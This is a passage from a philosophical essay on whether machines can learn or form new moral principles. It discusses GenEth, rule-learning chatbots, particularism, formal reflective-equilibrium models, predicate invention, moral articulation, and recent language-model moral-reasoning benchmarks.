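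GenEth can reveal that a factor is missing, which Horty's reason model had no comparable way of doing, but the ethicist has to supply the factor. (Some learning programs can introduce a concept themselves, which computer scientists call predicate invention.) The procedure also works equally well with bad reasons. An ethicist who challenged only poor patients could remove the contradiction by entering poverty as a feature.

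### Testing the principles on ethicists

The Andersons compared GenEth's answers with those of five ethicists, one of whom had worked on the project. The test consisted of 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. A majority agreed with it on every question, and all five did on 17.

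The overall agreement rate includes the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent. The lowest rate for any one ethicist was 75 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the trainer's verdicts, but only the remaining questions test whether the principle extends to new cases.

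The most disputed questions concerned refused treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had assumed a consensus in MedEthEx. They suggest that GenEth could do better if the questions were reworded to point more clearly to the relevant ethical features. That would probably increase agreement, but it would also weaken the test, because an ethicist who reads a case in the program's own terms has less chance to notice what those terms leave out.

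### Learning what a company's code means

Professional codes suit such learners because, like the engineers' code, they are too abstract to settle many cases. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) propose a customer-service chatbot that learns detailed rules under its company's code of ethics. The chatbot starts with a few rules, such as one that says giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then enters example conversations and labels the replies. The learner revises its rules after each example instead of starting again.

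Their worked example has six steps, of which these four show the method best:

1. A reply advertises a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence. The trainer labels it unethical, and the learner adopts the rule that every reply is unethical.
2. A reply about another product has supporting evidence, and the trainer labels it acceptable. The learner narrows the rule to replies that lack such evidence.
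3. A reply tells the customer that she will get fat without the product. It exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical.
4. A reply exploits the customer's emotions but spreads no false belief, and the trainer labels it acceptable. The learner adds a rule that it is unethical to spread a false belief.

The rules fill gaps in the code, and a manager can read and correct them. But no rule that fits the label in step 4 can classify a reply as unethical merely for exploiting emotions, which the manager might not want. The salesman who used carefully chosen truths to sell something to a grieving widow would have done nothing wrong under such rules, provided he had evidence for his claims. Dyoub and colleagues had wanted to teach the chatbot that it is unethical to manipulate customers through fear or sadness, so a single label can undo part of what a trainer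 intends.

The trainer also had to recognise when a reply exploited emotions or spread a false belief, which is most of the difficulty in a real conversation. The experiment used a small set of examples, and Dyoub and colleagues left tests in real chats to future work.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

All these programs assume that correct verdicts follow a pattern that a principle can express. Philosophers debate whether morality is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of principles could give the right verdict in every case. Moral generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and moral particularists deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, as writing that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind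 of person". Such a person sees situations in a distinctive way, and McDowell thinks no set of principles fully captures this ability.

Generalists reply that people could see an answer directly even if there are rules. A fluent speaker can see that a sentence is ungrammatical without thinking of a rule, but grammar may still have rules. So McDowell's description of moral experts could be accurate even if a program could learn principles that match their verdicts.

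Dancy generalises from cases like his liar's poker example to a view called the holism of reasons, which implies that a feature can even count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Nate Jackson (2016) recounts two of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen. When a father cannot painlessly remove a pin from his daughter's heel, the pain he causes does not count against removing it.

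If Dancy is right, MedEthEx and GenEth use the wrong format, because lower bounds do not let a duty favor an act in one case and count against it in another. This does not rule out other formats. Generalists think principles can allow for context, as Horty's defaults do, such as "return what you borrow, unless it is stolen". The chatbot's rules can include such exceptions. Dancy answers that even if such principles were true, they would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists respond that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were simply pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that such pleasures are good, even though the value of pleasure would depend on context.

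Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern, because otherwise people could not learn moral terms. They start from the way verdicts respond to facts. Someone hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. Later still, she finds out that many more people died as a result, and returns to her original verdict. The argument then proceeds roughly as follows:

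1. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to actions that were not among the examples.
3. If right actions had no pattern in common at the level of non-moral facts, the examples would give people no guidance about new actions.
4. So there must be such a pattern.

A particularist can reject the third step by arguing that right actions may resemble one another only in moral respects, which people learn to recognise by coming to care about the right things. A child who understands why teasing hurts can recognise a form of cruelty she has never seen, even if cruel acts share no non-moral pattern. This reply fits MedEthEx fairly well, because a person must judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous or a harm severe before the program learns anything, and those judgments are already partly evaluative. A particularist could therefore accept that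 the program found a pattern in people's evaluations but deny that it could have found one in non-moral facts alone. Dancy would not accept even this, because he also rejects principles that connect one moral concept with another.

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a pattern is not necessarily a moral principle. Most generalists and particularists accept that two actions cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. This guarantees true generalisations that connect non-moral facts with moral verdicts, but such a generalisation might be an enormous list of possible actions described in full detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides agree that such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would include irrelevant details and explain nothing. A neural network might learn to predict verdicts accurately from a pattern that nobody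 could state more briefly than a list of this kind.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give another argument for generalism. They think people can judge reliably in a full range of new situations only if a finite number of considerations matter and affect one another in regular ways. Critics reply that people acquire knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and that even wise people are less reliable than McKeever and Ridge assume.

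Codifiability is trivial for MedEthEx's 18 profiles, because someone could list the verdicts. A particularist has to claim that two patients can share a profile and still call for different treatment, which is the kind of clash that GenEth detects. If there is a manageable pattern, ethicists who keep entering cases of one type should eventually be able to stop adding features, whereas if particularists are right, new cases will keep requiring them. In the driving example, three of the five cases after the first needed new features or a wider scale, but six cases are far too few to show whether the additions would ever stop.

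## Revising principles and forming new moral concepts

A program might accept both the rule "every lie is wrong" and the verdict that one may lie to the man with the knife, but it cannot consistently keep both. It could drop the verdict, as Kant would have advised, change the rule, or add a new concept. In 1797 the writer Benjamin Constant proposed that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. With the concept of a right to the truth, the program could still forbid every lie except those told to people like the man with the knife.

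Any of these changes would restore consistency, so logic does not determine which one to make. In GenEth, an ethicist made the choice, but a system that revises its own principles needs a procedure for choosing.

### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described such a procedure in the 1950s for rules of inference. Roughly, people should change a rule if it permits an inference they cannot accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the goal reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when she has adjusted both her principles and her judgments so that they fit each other.

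The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", from those about particular situations up to first principles. So "every lie is wrong" can be one of a person's starting judgments, and she can give it up like any other. An older edition of the entry adds that she may also acquire new beliefs in the process, and that consistency is not enough, because some of her beliefs have to support or explain others.

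Critics complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague to guide anyone. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) summarise the objection that the method tells people to consider all their reasons and resolve conflicts in the way they judge best, which is all they could do anyway. A program could not follow that instruction.

### A model that a computer can run

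Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced the vague instruction with a score and two rules. They represent a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict, as long as she does not accept both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

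Their main illustration uses seven abstract sentences. These moral sentences fit the same pattern:

1. Deceiving people is wrong when it exploits them, and permissible when it saves a life or gives them a pleasant surprise.
2. Every lie is wrong.
3. It is wrong to mislead a grieving widow with carefully chosen truths to make a sale.
4. It is permissible to lie to the man with the knife.
5. It is wrong to lie to the widow to make a sale.
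6. It is wrong to lie to keep a birthday party secret.
7. It is wrong to lie about one's age out of vanity.

Given the obvious facts, sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4.

The score rewards three things. Account (A) measures how closely a theory's content matches the current commitments. Systematicity (S) is higher when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness (F) measures how far the current commitments respect the initial ones. For seven sentences, the definitions are:

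A = 1 − (D/7)²
S = 1 − ((n − 1)/m)²
F = 1 − (E/7)²
Score = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.1F

D adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that it implies but the person has not accepted. n is the number of principles in the theory, and m is the number of sentences in its content. E counts the initial commitments that the current ones contradict or omit. Beisbart and colleagues chose the three weights for their examples.

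The person alternates between picking the theory with the highest score given her commitments and picking the commitments with the highest score given that theory. She stops when neither step changes anything. This always happens eventually because there are finitely many states and, setting aside any arbitrary theory she starts with, every change raises the score.

Suppose she starts with sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5. She believes that every lie is wrong but also that one may lie to the man with the knife. In the first step, sentence 1 as the only principle scores 0.982, while sentence 2 scores 0.940, so she adopts sentence 1. In the second step, keeping her old belief that every lie is wrong alongside the new theory would score at most 0.993. Giving it up and accepting everything the theory implies scores 0.998, so she does that. She now holds a new principle that contradicts one she held before,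 and she reaches a new verdict, that the lie about the birthday party is permissible. By the definitions used for novelty, the new principle is a revising principle.

Once she has adopted sentence 1 as her theory, she gives up "every lie is wrong" only if account weighs more than faithfulness. If a designer reversed those two weights, the system would be less ready to revise its principles.

The pool of sentences matters even more. Beisbart and colleagues assume that it contains all the relevant sentences from the beginning, so sentence 1 was available only because somebody had written it down. Without it, the same procedure leaves the person with "every lie is wrong" as her only principle, and she concludes that she may not lie to the man with the knife. She also stops believing that it is wrong to mislead the widow with carefully chosen truths. Her principle neither contradicts nor covers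 that belief, and the better fit from dropping it outweighs the small loss of faithfulness to her initial beliefs.

The model can overturn a principle, but it can only replace it with one from the pool. A person can accept, deny or leave open each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, sets of commitments. These include every possible theory.

### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues ran the seven-sentence example from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95 per cent of the runs, the process stopped at a state with the highest possible score. Of these states, 75 per cent were full equilibria, in which the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. In another 500 runs, with four fixed starting points and randomly varied weights, the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

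Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants on pools of 12 to 18 sentences. The results were mostly consistent, but full equilibria were rather rare, and performance depended so heavily on the weights and the pool that they drew no general conclusion about which variant is best. Their closing chapter, *Summary*, explains why nobody has run the original model on a realistic debate. One reconstruction of a single famous article on trolley cases needs 25 sentences, which gives about 850 billion sets of commitments to compare at each step. Variants that change one sentence at a time avoid this problem, but they can stop at a state that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall.

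The process can have more than one outcome. Someone who starts with sentences 3 to 7, five verdicts without a general principle, can end up with either sentence 1 or sentence 2, and the program breaks the tie at random. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a large study by Andreas Freivogel in which people with different starting points seldom reached the same view, although they usually moved closer together. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a different model and also found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Two machines with the same procedure but different initial verdicts could therefore end up with different principles, each in perfect equilibrium.

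### Does the method only tidy up prejudice?

In 1985 the philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". A slaveholder, for example, could make his opinions about slaves, property and work highly coherent. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes a similar charge, that checking for coherence only makes explicit and consistent "what is essentially already there". If so, the method would only state principles that were already implicit in a person's views.

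The woman who gave up her initial conviction that "every lie is wrong" is a counterexample to the strongest version of this charge. But a defender needs more than one constructed example. In the poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of axioms for the initial commitments and fits everything to it. The other drops a commitment at random if the commitments are inconsistent, and otherwise leaves them alone. Across 11,250 set-ups, the model did better than these procedures for some weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity over faithfulness.

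This answers the charge of conservatism but not the worry about prejudice. A procedure that moves people further from their starting points helps the slaveholder only if it moves him in the right direction. On the six-sentence pool, the woman moved a long way and ended up with worse opinions than before.

A better reply is that reflective equilibrium can take in new information. Brun and colleagues report Manuel Cordes's example of double jeopardy, the principle in British law that nobody should stand trial twice for the same crime. DNA testing made it possible to show, years after an acquittal, that the accused had been guilty. Many people then felt that such a person should not go free, and English law now allows a second trial for certain serious crimes if there is new and compelling evidence. Lawmakers reached the new principle by drawing on a new fact as well as what they already believed.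 The case of the food tins also involved a new fact, but this time the fact led people to abandon a principle instead of deriving a further duty from it.

Another reply is to filter the input. Rawls wanted to exclude judgments that people make when upset or hesitant. Norman Daniels, who developed the "wide" version of reflective equilibrium that includes background theories, suspected that some of these filters beg moral questions. Beisbart and Brun would leave the filtering to background theories about when intuition, memory or perception is reliable, and those theories would also be open to revision. This is sensible, but someone still has to supply the slaveholder with a background theory on which his intuitions about slaves are worthless. A program with a fixed pool could not find that theory unless someone had put it there.

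### Inventing a predicate

One could let a program change what its sentences mean. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes a method in which a person works with a proof assistant to formalise an argument. The first attempt usually fails a logical test, so the person revises the "meaning postulates" (axioms that connect the concepts) and tries again. These revisions change the concepts, but the person proposes them.

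In predicate invention, a learning program proposes the new concept itself. Suppose a program can describe whether one person lied to, frightened or drugged another, and whether the second person then bought something from the first or voted for him. People have judged all six combinations wrong. The program could learn six rules, one for each. It could also introduce a predicate p and manage with five:

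- p(x, y) if x lied to y.
- p(x, y) if x frightened y.
- p(x, y) if x drugged y.
- x wronged y if p(x, y) and y then bought something from x.
- x wronged y if p(x, y) and y then voted for x.

A program that prefers fewer rules will choose the second version. The program has no name for p, but a reader would probably call it "manipulated". In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine presented CIGOL, a program that proposed predicates in this way and prompted its user to name them.

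Logically, p is an abbreviation, like "white lie", so it may not be a new concept. Replacing "p(x, y)" with "x lied to, frightened or drugged y" gives the same verdicts. The salesman who misled the widow with carefully chosen truths did none of these things, so his conduct is still not wrong under the rules with p.

An abbreviation can still affect what the program learns next. Suppose people judge that a nephew did wrong when he frightened his aunt into changing her will. With p, the program can extend this verdict to the use of lies or drugs in a single rule, which is as short as a rule that covers only frightening. Without p, the wider principle would take three rules, so a program that favors short theories would choose the narrow one. The invented concept makes it easier to learn a principle that covers cases people haven't judged, even though the old vocabulary could have expressed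 that principle.

A recursive definition, which uses the new predicate to define itself, does more. Take responsibility for orders:

- x is behind an act if x did it.
- x is behind an act if x ordered y to do something and y is behind the act as a result.

The new predicate covers chains of orders of any length, such as a general ordering a colonel to order a captain to shoot a prisoner. Without it, the program can describe a chain of any fixed length, but in first-order logic no single formula built from "ordered" and "did" covers chains of every length. The program can now state a principle that it could not state before, "everyone behind a killing must answer for it". In an army with a known number of ranks, a very long formula would cover every possible chain, so the gain is smaller in practice.

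New kinds of input can also let a program distinguish cases that new definitions cannot. If its records describe two salesmen in the same terms, no concept it defines from those records will separate them, even if one of them waited until the widow was crying. The same is true of two patients with the same profile in GenEth. A program that received recordings of the conversations could tell the salesmen apart and might learn to recognise that sort of timing, although people would first have to decide that recordings were worth collecting.

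### Fodor's argument

Someone could object that the program's language allowed recursive definitions all along, so even "behind an act" was available from the start. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this kind of objection into a general argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). It goes roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept, one has to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test it against examples.
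2. To form the right hypothesis, one must already be able to represent what the concept applies to.
3. Anyone who can do that already has a concept with the same content.
4. So nobody can learn a truly new concept.

In the example, the program could only test the hypothesis that p covers lying, frightening and drugging because it already had those three concepts and the word "or". Fodor accepted that people can build complex concepts from simpler ones in this way. But he thought most everyday concepts are not complex, and concluded that people do not learn them. Experience may trigger such concepts, much as it may trigger an instinct.

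One can argue that being able to form a concept is different from already having it. If a system already had everything it could express, then a novelist who knows the alphabet could never write anything new. A system that could express "behind an act" may never do so, just as a hospital may never derive the principle about consent that its rules imply.

The first step is also doubtful. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that children learn to recite "one, two, three" as placeholders before they know what the numbers mean, then work out the meanings by noticing how the order of the words matches the sizes of sets. Fodor's defenders reply that the child must already be able to represent "one more" to notice the match. Artificial neural networks pose a more direct challenge because their training does not involve stating hypotheses. Training adjusts their numbers until they respond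 to some pattern that nothing in the network needs to have represented beforehand. A defender of Fodor can say that the design of the network fixes which patterns it could ever learn, but this again counts what a system could do as something it already has.

Even if Fodor was right, his argument would not distinguish machines from people, because he meant it to apply to people. If he was right, the concept of manipulation was no newer to the philosopher who first wrote about it than to the program that represented it as p.

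### How people found the words

The history of moral concepts suggests that forming new ones can also involve finding words for experiences people already sense are wrong. Matthew Congdon's philosophy book *Moral Articulation* examines recent concepts such as "sexual harassment", "genocide" and "hate speech". A symposium on the book in Syndicate discusses Carmita Wood, an American office worker whose boss subjected her to unwanted kisses. She knew that something was wrong but had no good word for it. In the mid-1970s, she joined a group led by the activist Lin Farley, whose members compared their experiences and found them remarkably alike. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but chose "sexual harassment" because it also covered subtle but persistent behaviour.

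Congdon calls this process moral articulation. It often begins with a "discursive breakdown", when someone senses that an experience matters morally but cannot put it into words. The sense already has some structure, so she can reject descriptions that do not fit. A successful articulation is faithful to the experience but, unlike a description of the sea, also changes what it describes. For example, a woman who learns to call her boss's behaviour harassment may stop blaming herself and start making plans. Congdon also argues that new moral concepts can change what it is for human beings to live well.

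In the *Syndicate* symposium, Linh Mac objects that Congdon conflates being unable to find words that already exist with needing words that nobody has yet. Gaining the words can transform how a person sees her life in both cases, but only the second calls for a new concept. Mac also thinks Congdon draws too sharp a line between describing and articulating, because "unwanted kisses" was already an accurate description, and the women could discover what their experiences had in common only because they could describe them. This makes their achievement look a little more like predicate invention, in which a system groups existing descriptions.

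"Genocide" fits that comparison well. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word in 1944. A decade earlier, he had tried "barbarity" and "vandalism" for related crimes. The United Nations convention of 1948 defines genocide as any of several listed acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. The definition uses only older terms, so one could eliminate the word as easily as p. But Lemkin contributed more than an abbreviation. He maintained that destroying a people is a distinct crime, beyond the murder of each of its members. This was a new principle for international law even though older words could express it, so whether a concept can be eliminated is a poor test of its moral importance.

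A program could do some of what Farley's group did. It could sort thousands of complaints by similarity, identify a cluster that no existing category covers well, and suggest a definition. The first step, recognizing a wrong that people had not yet put into words, would be harder. By Susan Brownmiller's account, when Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she gave "personal reasons" for leaving her job, and the state rejected her claim. A program that learned from such files would have missed the wrong because it depended on what people had already managed to say, whereas Wood could test each phrase against her own experience.

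Emotion was part of that test. According to Mac, women's rage at what had happened to them helped them form the concept. Rawls's filter, which removes judgments people make when upset, might have excluded the evidence they needed. A program could give extra weight to angry complaints, but it would need a way to distinguish the anger of people like Wood from that of a boss who resents losing a privilege.

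Philosophers disagree about how much such concepts add. Michele Moody-Adams holds that the fundamental concepts needed to condemn the subordination of women, such as justice, equality and dignity, were always available in principle, and that people misread them or failed to act on them. Eriksen and Hämäläinen, in *Moral Change in Philosophy and Anthropology*, quote Robert Baker's complaint that even philosophers who once brought about moral change prefer to describe it as reinterpreting principles everyone already shared. If Moody-Adams is right, a system that started with a rich enough concept of equality could have reached the ban on sexual harassment by specification. Congdon thinks this view misses how much people had to rethink about work, sex and privacy. Wood's case does not settle the dispute, because the women in the group could have been applying an old idea of dignity and changing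 it at the same time.

It is also hard to tell whether a new concept is an improvement. Kristina Gehrman points out that same-sex marriage opened up new ways to live, but that some critics regard marriage itself as a patriarchal institution. If they are right, people may find out only after the change that they have extended a harmful institution. Mark Hopwood adds that if the idea of a good human life changes along with moral concepts, it cannot also be the standard for judging those changes. He would appeal instead to a higher Good. Congdon replies that such a Good is either a fixed moral standard, which Hopwood wanted to avoid, or too abstract to guide anyone. Beisbart and colleagues' model offers a simpler standard, a score that stays the same throughout. But the score measures fit and simplicity, so a bad concept would score higher than a good one if it were simpler and fit better.

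### Moral pioneers

Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, describes people who found new kinds of good action as moral pioneers. He writes that moral imagination, the ability to develop and pass on new notions of good, "belongs to human beings alone". He bases this on a comparison with other animals. Elephants protect people who have been kind to them and dolphins hold up injured companions, but he sees no sign that any other species invents new kinds of good or evil. As far as he knows, no other primate has come up with the idea of owning another. The comparison does not include machines, and in a footnote Nielsen expects artificial general intelligence to change this, so his claim does not support the view that machines could never form new notions of good.

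One of Nielsen's examples is Bishop Gregory of Nyssa, who in 379 gave the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. Gregory argued that human beings are made in God's image and that nobody can own what belongs to God alone. Nielsen calls this a new "moral primitive", a basic idea from which people can build others. But the idea that humans are made in God's image comes from Genesis, and Gregory's audience already believed it. Their beliefs about God conflicted with their acceptance of slavery, and Gregory resolved the conflict by rejecting slavery. A program with both beliefs in its pool could have detected the conflict, but it might well have resolved it in favor of slavery. Almost everything else that people in 379 believed about society supported slavery, so a high weight on fitting existing commitments would have counted against Gregory's conclusion.

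Zell Kravinsky, an American businessman, gave a kidney to a stranger in 2003. He had read that a donor's risk of dying was about 1 in 4,000, and reasoned that refusing a kidney to someone who would otherwise die meant valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. He deduced this from one fact and the premise that all lives count equally, and a rule-based program could have done the same once somebody gave it the figure. Nielsen still counts it as an act of moral imagination, which is reasonable because most people who accept the premise had not noticed what it seems to require, or did not want to. Nielsen admits that he did not want to.

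Nielsen lists several heuristics for moral discovery. Some look easy to automate, such as checking for inconsistency, asking how much further a principle could be extended, or applying a rule to beings it used to exclude. A program can replace "citizen" with "human being" or "animal" in every rule it has and derive what follows, but it would still need to judge the results. Another heuristic is sustained and intimate contact with a moral problem. For example, Joyce Roush, a nurse who gave a kidney to a stranger in 1999, worked with the families of people who had just died and had been present at more than a thousand deaths. The philosopher Simone Weil left teaching to work on factory assembly lines because she thought that some kinds of suffering can be understood only by experiencing them. If she was right, a program could not understand that suffering just by reading everything she wrote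 about the factory.

People had considered giving kidneys to strangers since the late 1950s, well before Roush did, but according to a 1971 paper, others found such offers "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". Two things were still needed: an easier operation, which the surgeon Lloyd Ratner and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, and somebody willing to donate publicly. A program could have recommended the donation as soon as the operation became safe enough, but it could not have donated a kidney itself. After the news of Roush's operation, more than 50 people called the hospital to volunteer, and a printed recommendation would probably not have had the same effect.

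## What language models add

People had to supply the three duties in MedEthEx, the factors in Horty's reason model, and the pool of sentences in the model of reflective equilibrium. A large language model already has words for duties, harms, dignity and manipulation, so it can generate a feature or principle that its user had not thought of. But it was trained on so much text that it is hard to prove that anything it generates is new.

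### A procedure without written rules

A language model is rule-based only in the wide sense. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes these through many layers of arithmetic with learned parameters, often billions of them. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The parameters stay the same during a conversation, and no single parameter stands for a moral rule such as "do not lie".

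Developers first adjust the model's parameters until it predicts text well, including sermons, court judgments, advice columns and philosophy papers. They then train it further to give replies that people prefer or that fit written guidelines. This later training probably makes the model less likely to defend a moral view that most raters would find strange, and some new principles seem strange at first.

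Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, was an early attempt to teach a language model morality. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) describes the Norm Bank as a record of the participants' views rather than a standard of right and wrong. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save your child is okay, and that killing one to please your child is wrong. It could judge many situations that nobody had labelled, but it didn't state any principles behind its verdicts. Any ranking of duties it had learned was somewhere in its parameters, where nobody could read it.

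Current language models will state a moral principle when asked, but it is hard to show that the principle did not come from their training text. One would have to search trillions of words for the same idea in any wording, and most developers do not publish that text. A search that found nothing would still be weak evidence, because it might have missed a paraphrase. This was easier to check for MedEthEx, which learned from four verdicts that anyone could read.

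### Points the philosophers left out

A more manageable baseline is what a philosopher wrote about the same case. In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a rubric listing the points a good analysis should make, and a language model checks which of them an answer makes. Even strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

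Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, considered this comparison unfair because the models had written essays, which have to leave things out, while the philosophers had written lists. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6, 88.0 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points, whereas the same models' essays had scored around 70.

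Four much smaller models captured between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge, but the checking model may also have accepted loose matches. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the measure is probably a poor test of which model thinks better about morality.

The points that appeared on only one side matter more for novelty. To find them, Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' rubrics with those of 11 models, using a numerical measure of text similarity and also having GPT-5.4 read both rubrics. They counted a point as unique to one side only if both methods agreed. On 100 dilemmas, this left 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made.

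These totals add up 11 separate comparisons, so a point that every model made, or a philosopher's point that every model missed, could count 11 times. The average per model and dilemma is about five points against two. Zhu and Lazar picked the 100 dilemmas where the similarity measure had found the most unmatched human points, which favoured the philosophers. The choice of judge may have favoured the models, particularly GPT-5.4, which judged its own rubrics and had the most lopsided result, 741 points to 167.

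A longer list also has more room for points that the other side lacks. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the philosophers about 23. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about as many as the philosophers and still came out ahead, by 418 to 256.

The kinds of points on each side matter more than the totals:

| Kind of point | Only philosophers | Only models |
|---|---|---|
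| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Role obligations or boundaries | 176 | 173 |
| Uncertainty and limited perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |

Most of the models' lead comes from the last two rows, which include advice to separate facts from assumptions, present both sides fairly and suggest practical steps. This advice is good, but it is mostly about how to think through a dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that one can dispute whether such points are moral considerations at all. In the first three rows, the models lead by only 1,448 to 1,330. Under a finer classification, the models made many more unique points about deception or manipulation (185 to 23), while the philosophers made more about general duties or rights (101 to 31), which are the closest thing in these lists to moral principles.

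In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write a feature about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. Only GPT-5.4 identified the journalist's lifelong love of the band as a possible source of bias, and only the philosopher pointed out that the other members might be blameless. Neither idea is new to ethics, and newspapers have long had rules about conflicts of interest. The ideas are also not yet principles. The journalist's love of the band becomes part of a principle only when somebody specifies what follows from it, for example that fans should not cover the people they admire, or that they may if they tell their readers.

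A rubric is also the wrong place to look for a new idea. MoReBench's instructions require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar had models check the philosophers' criteria against this requirement and rewrite the 44 per cent that failed, which raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. One failed criterion rewarded an answer for describing the bad precedent someone would set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The rewritten version requires only that an answer discuss the significance of the advice and the person's reasons for hesitating. This may well be fairer to the models, but a consideration that nobody had thought of before would fail the same requirement, because most good answers would not include it.

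### Options beyond the two on offer

Some dilemmas look hard only because they are described as having two options. For example, Nora has promised to keep Omar's drinking secret, but he drives drunk. Her choice is described as keeping the secret or telling his relative. She could also keep it on condition that he hands over his car keys, or give him a day to tell his relative himself. The last option suggests a principle that the first two don't: people who create a danger should get the first chance to end it.

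In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can come up with options beyond the two in a dilemma. They collected 307 dilemmas, 156 based on film plots and 151 about situations an AI system might face. They defined two kinds of alternative. A compromise keeps at least one core aim of each original option. A reframed alternative changes the dilemma by introducing a new moral principle, bringing in someone the description left out, or changing the time span or the institutions involved. Each alternative had to be realistic and no longer than about 25 words.

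People with graduate training wrote both kinds of alternative for 164 of the dilemmas, and 13 models did the same. The researchers compared the human alternatives with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 122B. In head-to-head comparisons of reframed alternatives, the human ones won 23.7 per cent of the time, and the models' won between 53.5 and 67.7 per cent. Two expert evaluators also scored the alternatives for "moral novelty" from 0 to 100. The human alternatives scored 66.5, Qwen's 82.3, Claude's 83.8 and GPT-5's 91.0.

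These are some of the best results for language models in this area, but they concern a small kind of novelty. The researchers define reframing as adding something to the dilemma as described, so an alternative is compared only with two options and a short story. One that every social worker would think of could score well. The researchers also explicitly asked the models for a reframed alternative and explained what that meant. As with the BACON programs, people had already decided that it was worth looking beyond the usual options.

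The models' advantage was smaller on feasibility, where GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 43.8 per cent of comparisons, the human ones 43.0 and Qwen's 33.8. Choi and colleagues judged the alternatives as text and did not test them in practice.

They also measured how often people and models chose one of the two added alternatives. Human participants did so in 60.4 per cent of dilemmas when people had written the alternatives and in 62.2 per cent when GPT-5 had. For 15 language models, the average rates were 41.0 and 82.0 per cent. The human and GPT-5 alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap between the models' two rates. But models may also prefer options written in the style of a model, which would be a problem for any system in which one model proposes principles and another picks the best.

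### Judgments that fit together

Alizadeh and colleagues tried to get moral judgments out of language models without giving them any human labels to learn from. They used Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It starts from a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the true-or-false labels with the highest score:

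score = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

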